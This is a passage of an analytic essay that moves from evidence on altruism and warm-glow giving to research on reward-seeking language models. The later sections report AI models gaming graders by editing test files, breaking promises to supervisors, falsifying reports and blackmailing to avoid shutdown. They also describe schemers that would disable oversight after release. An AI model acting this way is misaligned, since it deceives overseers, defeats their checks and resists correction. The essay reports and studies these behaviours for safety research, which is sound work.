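where *x* is what she keeps, *G* is the total the charity receives from everyone, and *g* is her own gift. If she cares about *G* but not about *g* for its own sake, she is a pure altruist. If she also likes being the one who gives, she gets what Andreoni called a *warm glow*.

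Suppose a donor has $100, others have given $20 to a charity, and her utility is ln *x* + ln *G*, where *x* is what she keeps and *G* is the charity's total. She does best by dividing the combined $120 equally, so she gives $40 and keeps $60. If the government taxes her $10 and passes it to the charity, the combined sum is still $120 and she still wants an equal division. She therefore cuts her gift to $30, which exactly offsets the $10 from the tax.

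A donor who cares only about the glow, with utility ln *x* + ln *g*, gives $50 before the tax. She gives $45 afterwards, but only because she is poorer. If the extra $10 had come from a stranger, she would still have given $50. A donor who values all three quantities equally, with utility ln *x* + ln *G* + ln *g*, reduces her gift from about $64 to about $56, or by roughly 80 cents for each dollar of tax.

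Crumpler and Grossman designed an experiment in 2008 that left pure altruists with no reason to give. Each participant received $10 and chose a charity. The experimenters gave the charity $10 minus whatever the participant gave, so it received $10 in total either way. About 57% of participants gave something, and the average gift was about a fifth of the $10.

Those gifts show that many people value something other than the total the charity receives, but they don't show that people gave for the sake of a feeling. In Andreoni's model, the term for one's own gift could represent a sense of duty just as well as pleasure. Some people may also have given because the experimenters seemed to expect it, or to save the experimenters money.

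Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) measured how much the glow matters when giving does some good. Each participant could pay for books for a particular child whose home had been damaged by fire. No other participant could give to that child, but a foundation also contributed. When the foundation raised its contribution from $4 to $10 and participants had $6 less to spend, they reduced their gifts by about 97% of that $6. When the contribution went from $28 to $34, they reduced their gifts by about 82% of the $6. The glow seems to have mattered relatively more once a child already had plenty of books. The researchers concluded that concern for the child explained most of the giving and the glow was weak.

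The two experiments are compatible. Crumpler and Grossman removed the altruistic reason to give and found that another reason remained, while Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie left both reasons in place and compared their strength. The first test also applies to a rescue. If a lifeguard is certain to reach the drowning strangers first, a bystander who wants them to live can stay on the shore, but one who wants to be their rescuer will still dive in.

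### Pleasure, reality and wanting

If people ultimately want only pleasant experiences, they should not mind whether the experiences are real. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, while she floated in a tank believing it was all happening. He expected most people to refuse. In a survey that the philosopher Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84% of students refused.

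They may have refused because they didn't want to give up the life they had. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer. He asked students to imagine learning that such a machine had produced their lives so far, and that they could stay connected or leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 50% when he said they were really rich artists in Monaco and 87% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

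If students cared overwhelmingly about reality, most should have left in every version, so the refusals of Nozick's offer partly reflect attachment to a familiar life. Hedonism still doesn't explain the choices, because a pure hedonist has no reason to prefer a familiar life unless it is more pleasant, and half the students turned down the life in Monaco. Someone attached to her friends might stay in the machine because she still thinks of them as her friends. The students were also only guessing about an impossible choice, and a momentary agent could refuse the machine because the thought of the tank disgusts it.

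Experiments on rats separate pleasure from motivation more directly, and support Berridge's distinction between "wanting" a reward and "liking" it. Rats lick their lips when they like a taste, much as babies do. When researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar.

The opposite can also happen. In 2013, Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats hated it and kept away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to give them a craving for salt they had never had. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt in their new condition, so nothing in their experience could have taught them to expect pleasure from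 the salt.

Garson thinks such results don't refute hedonism about people, because nobody seems to have documented the same split in a person. But the rats do show that an animal can pursue something it has only ever disliked, so we can't infer from a strong desire that pleasure is causing it. Claiming that the rats must have found the lever satisfying as they ran to it would add nothing unless there were some sign of satisfaction besides the running.

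### Why evolution might favour direct concern

Sober and Wilson thought that experiments could not settle the question, because helping could always be explained by internal rewards, so they looked to evolution instead. Natural selection has made parents look after their children, and Sober and Wilson compare two rules that would produce this behavior. A parent with the hedonistic rule does whatever she believes will give her the most pleasure and the least pain, and caring for her child pleases her. A parent with the altruistic rule does whatever she believes will most improve her child's welfare.

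They argue that both rules were equally available to evolution, since each needs only a mind with beliefs and desires. Neither should use more energy, because wanting one thing takes no more calories than wanting another. But the altruistic rule should be more reliable, because the hedonistic parent must notice that her child is in trouble and also believe that helping will feel better than anything else she could do.

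Suppose parents of both kinds notice 95 emergencies in 100, and the hedonist's feelings prompt him to help in 98% of those. The altruist then responds to 95 emergencies and the hedonist to 0.95 × 98, or about 93. Even a difference this small could matter a great deal over many generations.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objects that evolution doesn't always find the best design. He also suggests that the hedonist might have an unshakeable belief that caring for her child will bring her pleasure, which would make her as dependable as the altruist. Garson replies that she would still need this extra belief, and a mutation could prevent it from developing.

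This reply is less decisive than it sounds, because extra parts can also make a system more reliable. If a parent feels pain when her child cries, pride when she cares for it and guilt when she doesn't, she has three chances to respond correctly. If each feeling failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together only once in a thousand. The same reasoning favours a parent who has these feelings and also wants her child to be well for its own sake. Sober and Wilson would count her as an altruist, since they claim only that some ultimate desires concern other people.

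Brunero raises a more basic difficulty. He imagines a parent who always follows the altruistic rule, but has it only because it brings her warm feelings and spares her guilt. She behaves exactly like the altruist, so selection, which acts on behaviour, cannot favour one over the other. If Sober and Wilson reply that the two would behave differently, then psychologists could observe the difference, and the appeal to evolution was unnecessary.

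The first half of this dilemma isn't quite right, since when two animals behave identically, selection can also favour the one whose brain needs less energy. The second half seems correct. One parent can be more reliable than another only if it acts in some emergencies where the other doesn't, though these might be too rare to show up in a laboratory.

Brunero also doubts that his imagined parent is selfish. Sober and Wilson compare people who help for internal rewards to a heroin addict who helps others to get his drug. The addict *believes* that helping will get him heroin, and would stop if it didn't. Most people who feel warm after helping don't help because of such a belief. They feel warm because they want the other person to be well, and the feeling may sustain that desire, as in Garson's reinforcement hedonism. We should expect such a parent to do what an altruist would in the emergency.

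### From small costs to self-sacrifice

Participants in these experiments gave up a few hours or dollars, or agreed to shocks they never received, but none were asked to risk death. We can't assume that a motive strong enough for these sacrifices would also lead people to make much larger ones, particularly since the warning about clearly painful shocks changed what people did.

A greater sacrifice would not make the motive easier to identify either. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade might still be acting from guilt or the hope of heaven, or he may have misjudged the danger. Batson and Shaw add that the rewards of heroism may grow with the sacrifice. They therefore define altruism by the person's ultimate goal, not by how much he loses.

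Good Good Good's *No more 'heart vs. head'* describes research on people who gave up more than the students did. Some gave a kidney to a stranger, and others were "effective altruists", who direct much of their income or careers to wherever they think it will save the most lives. The researchers gave both groups questionnaires on empathy and reasoning, and concluded that either can inspire people to help. Unlike the experiments with Elaine, the questionnaires don't show whether donors acted for their own satisfaction or for the recipient's good. But they do cover reasoning as a motive, whereas Batson tested only empathy, and someone who chooses a charity by calculation may feel little for the people it saves.

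Ruling out selfishness does not establish altruism, because the encyclopedia article lists several other explanations for helping. A person might ultimately want to uphold a principle of justice or follow the customs of her society. She might also help out of habit or an inherited reflex, without pursuing any goal. Batson has written that there is no clear evidence on whether people hold moral principles as ultimate goals. Studies of very young children also leave open why people help. At 18 months, children will cross a room unasked to hand back a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. They are probably too young to be managing their reputations, but earlier praise may have taught them to help.

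These alternatives matter for predicting what a rescuer will do. A soldier who wants his comrades to live and one who obeys a rule to protect them might both jump on a grenade, but the second might also obey a rule against pushing a stranger onto it.

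## Language models that behave alike for different reasons

Researchers can give copies of a language model something like different beliefs about what will be rewarded and compare what the copies do, an experiment nobody can run on a person. This is useful in practice because models can behave alike in training for different reasons. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, an automated *grader* scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. One model might do what its developers intend, while another works out what the grader will reward and does that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both models can give the same answers and get the same scores.

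A game-playing agent from 2022 had a simpler version of this ambiguity. Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded it for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin (recounted in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). "It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predicted the same moves during training, but they predict different moves if the coin is placed elsewhere.

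Neither description mentions reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained model pursues. On Turner's account, if a designer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, each reward strengthens whatever processing has just led to it, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. The finished robot may do all of this without representing reward. If so, it would have no reason to use a delusion box, unlike the idealised reward agents, which are mathematically defined to pursue reward.

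Turner's argument means we can't infer that a model pursues reward from the fact that reward shaped it, just as we can't infer that a mother wants to spread her genes from the fact that selection shaped her. But the argument doesn't rule out a model that learns to pursue reward.

### Three families of motive

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to work out which motives training could produce. Their *behavioral selection model* treats training as selection among *cognitive patterns*, parts of a model's processing that influence what it does. When an action leads to reward, the reward strengthens the patterns behind that action, and those patterns continue to influence the model after its release. Patterns are most likely to survive if the actions they cause do the most to get them selected.

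Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which Mallen wrote, describes three families of motive that would do well:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that leads closely to selection, such as reward. They want it for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want something that they could bring about by having influence after release. They earn reward only as a means to that influence.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives that together happen to score well, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test answers directly into a program.

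The best-adapted members of each family act almost identically in training. Mallen describes an experiment, which he calls an *honest test*, that could tell some of them apart. The developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The table compares the three families with a model that wants to do the intended task.

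| What the model wants | Offered control of its reward | After release, when nobody can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| To do the intended task | Leaves the reward alone | Keeps doing the task |
| Reward on the current task (fitness-seeker) | Sets it to the maximum | May act as if it were still in training, or try to control its reward |
| A long-term goal of its own (schemer) | Leaves it alone, so that the developers release it | Disables oversight and gathers power |
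| Many narrow things (kludge) | Depends on which habits the offer triggers | Repeats what worked in training, and copes badly with very new situations |

The honest test offers the model what it supposedly wants without the work that normally produces it, like the pill that made staying feel better than saving the strangers. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Mallen thinks the model might well suspect that its developers would interrupt it and train the behaviour away. If they trained against models that failed the test, a reward-seeker might learn not to trust such offers.

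Fitness-seekers can also differ from one another, rather as the momentary and lifetime agents did. Many training methods reinforce an action according to its *return*,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, the other terms are later rewards, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.7, and a model can either take a reward of 0.6 now or do some preparation that leads to a reward of 1 two steps later. A model that wants the largest total for the task prepares, since 1 is more than 0.6. A model that wants the highest return on its present action takes the immediate reward, because preparing returns only 0.7² = 0.49.

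Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of a task, and Mallen expects the two kinds of model to behave identically in that case. He thinks the difference could still matter for safety. Taking over the world in one action would be close to impossible, so a model that cares only about its present action might be less dangerous than one that plans across a whole task.

A fitness-seeker might even give up reward to be released. Mallen worries that developers who weed out models that visibly chase reward could select for this kind, which is harder to notice.

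In 2026 Mallen noted that the behavioral selection model leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own goals, which may be the main source of its motives. Much human motivation comes from culture, and AI systems that share memories and talk to one another might likewise develop motives after release that no training process selected.

### Which motives training favours

Listing the motives that fit training does not tell us which one to expect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, analyse how a trait can spread even though the reward never mentions it. Let *s* be the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω the factor by which one training update changes the probability of that answer. If T is the average amount of the trait, the update changes it by

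ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user. An update makes each of these 1.15 times as likely and every other answer 0.9 times as likely. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.15 − 0.4 = 0.06, so agreement rises to 46%. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

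The researchers tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. A user suggested an answer to each question, but the reward depended only on whether the model was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. A plausible reason is that a suggestion that is right half the time is more reliable than a guess among four options, so a weak model gets more reward by agreeing. Someone who looked only at the reward would have predicted a model that wants correct answers.

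The equation tracked these changes closely, but calculating ω requires the model's probabilities both before and after the update. The equation therefore accounts for a change that has already happened, and does not by itself predict which traits will spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning dominates by the end of training if the training is diverse enough, even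 if such reasoning is very rare at first.

A cruder calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model succeeds at 2,000 training tasks, and each success strengthens by 1% both a habit that suits only that kind of task and a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. The strategy starts out a million times weaker than any of the habits. If all the tasks are of one kind, the habit and the strategy grow at the same rate, so the strategy stays a million times weaker. If there are ten equally common kinds, each habit grows on only 200 tasks, while the strategy grows on all 2,000. The strategy then grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 60 million, relative to each habit, and ends up about 60 times stronger than any of them.

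However, strategies other than seeking reward also work across many environments, such as doing arithmetic or, if the graders reward it, trying to do what the developers intend. Training in varied environments favours general motives over narrow ones, but it doesn't favour one general motive over another that earns the same scores. Geodesic, a research group that has built its own toy models, finds that the outcome can depend on which strategies a model happens to try first, because early successes make it try them more often. The same reward function could therefore produce models with different motives, and we would have to test the models to find out which motive each one had.

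### Giving one model two opposite beliefs

*Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a trained model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) measures it by changing those beliefs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes with them.

The simplest way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the model's instructions, but a capable model might not believe the statement or might recognise it as a test. When the researchers tried this, one model decided to side with users against the grader, reasoning that graders would reward it for that.

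They therefore changed the model's beliefs by *finetuning* it, which means giving it some further training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They describe an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might like Python programmers to build lists with a compact expression known as a comprehension, while users like them to write out a loop.
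2. A language model turns the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides. There are about 4,600 for each party. They describe what the party prefers but not how any AI responds, so the model being tested cannot simply imitate an example.
3. The researchers finetune one copy of the model on these documents. They finetune another copy on documents in which the two parties have swapped preferences.
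4. They give both copies ordinary programming tasks, which don't mention the documents, and count how often each copy writes comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two rates,

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

The gap is positive for a model that follows its grader, negative for one that follows users, and about zero for one that follows neither.

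The documents have to describe two parties who want opposite things. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models guessed what the others would think. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want it to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions. If the documents say that users want the opposite of what the grader wants, a model can't please users by following the grader.

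To check that the method detects the right motive, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the trained motive in all three versions. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour when users wanted the opposite. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader, and partly to weak training. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the result.

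They then tested four *checkpoints*, copies that OpenAI saved at different stages while training its o3 model to be more capable, without any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap between them changed little from checkpoint to checkpoint. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at remembering documents, since better memory should have affected every pairing. The trend toward the grader was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

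### A promise to a supervisor

Choosing between comprehensions and loops has no moral significance, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete its programming assignment. One copy of each checkpoint learned from its documents that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

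| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both checkpoints broke the promise less often when the *leadership* wanted the task completed, and the difference was much larger for the late checkpoint. A model that cared most about its developers' wishes would have broken it more often in that case. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, produced the same pattern.

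Højmark and colleagues convert the coding-style rates to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 10% is a change of 2.4, while a rise from 50% to 59% is less than 0.4. The gap in promise-breaking is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so it increases whether we measure it in percentage points or log-odds.

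The last group of models came from Redwood Research, which had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their work, which the researchers call *reward hacking*. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

A narrow habit does not easily explain this result. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only to edit test files, we would have no reason to expect it to write comprehensions after reading that its grader liked them. The documents it read never mentioned the method of cheating. Saying that the model tries to do what the grader rewards covers both behaviours, just as saying that an animal wants food covers its many ways of seeking it.

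### What the gap leaves open

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whatever it believed about the grader. The 40% rate therefore doesn't mean that believing in a ruthless grader led the early checkpoint to break more promises. At the late checkpoint, the 87% rate was close to the original, and most of the gap between the copies came from the other copy's drop to 9%. Comparing the copies removes any effect the two sets of documents shared, but finetuning could still have changed something besides the beliefs.

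The gap also doesn't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A schemer that wanted to avoid having its goals changed would also try to please the grader, and would break or keep the promise accordingly. It would behave differently from a model that seeks reward for its own sake only if it believed that a high score no longer helped it. An honest test might show the difference, but only if the model trusted its developers, and finetuning it to trust them could change the motive they were trying to measure.

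The o3 checkpoints all came from one training run, so the increase might not be typical. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that they needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and that finding no gap in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence about o3, though it is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

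Reward-seeking may also be limited to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 paper by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Hacker Opus cheated readily on benchmarks, but refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet. It would do both if its instructions said it would be graded and it could see a grader. "It wants reward" would therefore predict this model's behavior well in a test but poorly with an ordinary user.

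This makes it harder to predict behaviour after release from behaviour in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found that a model's belief about the purpose of a test helps to explain the difference. For example, a model that thinks the test rewards finishing the task may ignore a warning that it would otherwise obey.

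Researchers can also look inside a model for representations of its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found such representations even when the model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader. When the researchers suppressed them, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representations affected what the model did, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake.

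### The same answers, trained with different reasons

If a model's motive can vary while its training behaviour stays the same, developers might be able to change the motive without changing the behaviour. *Inoculation prompting*, which several groups described in 2025, tries to do this. Suppose some training tasks have faulty tests, and the model gets high scores by cheating. Ordinarily, it learns to do something its developers didn't ask for. With inoculation prompting, the developers add an instruction to these tasks that requests or permits cheating. The model may write the same cheating programs and earn the same reward, but a model that wants to follow instructions could now write them too. The developers hope that when they remove the instruction, the model will stop cheating and will not have become less trustworthy in general.

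The behavioral selection model gives a reason to expect this to work. Without the instruction, a model that does what its developers want scores worse than one that seeks reward, so training selects against it. With the instruction, the obedient model can score well too. But the reward-seeker still scores as highly as before, so the method removes a disadvantage for the obedient model without giving it an advantage.

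Højmark and colleagues call inoculation prompting a partial remedy that can still generalise badly. They cite 2026 research by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common methods of preventing broad misbehaviour can hide it behind *contextual triggers*. A model may look safe in most tests and still misbehave when its situation contains one of these triggers.

In an earlier experiment with a similar contrast, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, such as telling a bored user to try taking expired medicines. According to Astral Codex Ten, a model could learn to write the same kind of code without this wider change if the user explained that it was for a computer security class. The training fit the description "it wants to harm the user" only in the first case.

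The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports an experiment that varied the reasons in another way. Chloe Li and colleagues trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux, by pro-American values. They trained an identical model on documents that explained the same preferences by a concern for affordability. They then finetuned both models on the same statements of these preferences. The first model then took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion. Someone could have predicted this difference from the reasons in the documents, but not from the statements about cheese alone, which were the same for both models.

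The same team used explanatory documents to discourage models from harmful acts such as blackmail when the models learned they were about to be shut down. The average rate of such acts fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. An OpenAI method that trains models to reason about their rules reduced the rates only to 14% and 48%, respectively. These figures are not for inoculation prompting, and the team has not tested whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning, where reward-seeking is most likely to develop.

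### What a sceptic can still hold

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that any of the models feels anything. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a disposition, which they measure as a difference between two rates. Mallen likewise requires only that a model "behave as though it wants return", and points out that it need not reason about return at every step. The 78-point gap is not evidence that the model found breaking the promise satisfying. Fortnow could correctly add that the model's computations completely explain the gap.

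The mathematician Ann Dooms (2026) objects to ascribing human behaviour to AI agents. In her column *Laten we stoppen met de AI-agents menselijk gedrag toe te bedelen*, she argues that agents which escape from their environments and communicate in secret are showing serious design faults. They may well be, but an engineer who wants to correct a fault needs to know what it is. If the late o3 checkpoint has a general tendency to break promises, training it on examples of kept promises might help. If it instead does whatever it thinks the grader rewards, the same training might teach it only that this grader rewards keeping promises.

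A better reason to doubt that these models have a single, stable motive is that their behaviour is inconsistent. On tests that the researchers designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in only about 40% of transcripts. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as "somewhat incoherent", though it also finds that this misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Some of it looks more like the behaviour of the blue-minimizing robot. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that keeps writing in the style of a sensational headline however often the user asks it to stop. If the model wanted to please the user, we would expect it to stop, and wanting a high score is not a much better explanation when nobody is scoring it.

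Penalising a model for cheating is one way to tell whether it cheats out of habit or to reach a goal. If cheating is a habit, the penalty should make it rarer. If the model cheats because its goal is a high score, the penalty should instead lead it to look for ways to cheat without getting caught. Rob Wiblin, introducing Paul Christiano's 2026 lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises Christiano's view that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when their developers penalise them.

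The newest models rarely cheat where testers can see it. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. A model that wants to do its tasks properly would have a low rate, but so would one that wants high scores and has learned that graders now look for cheating. To help tell which kind a model is, developers could finetune two copies of it on opposite accounts of what its grader penalises, while keeping their own wishes the same.
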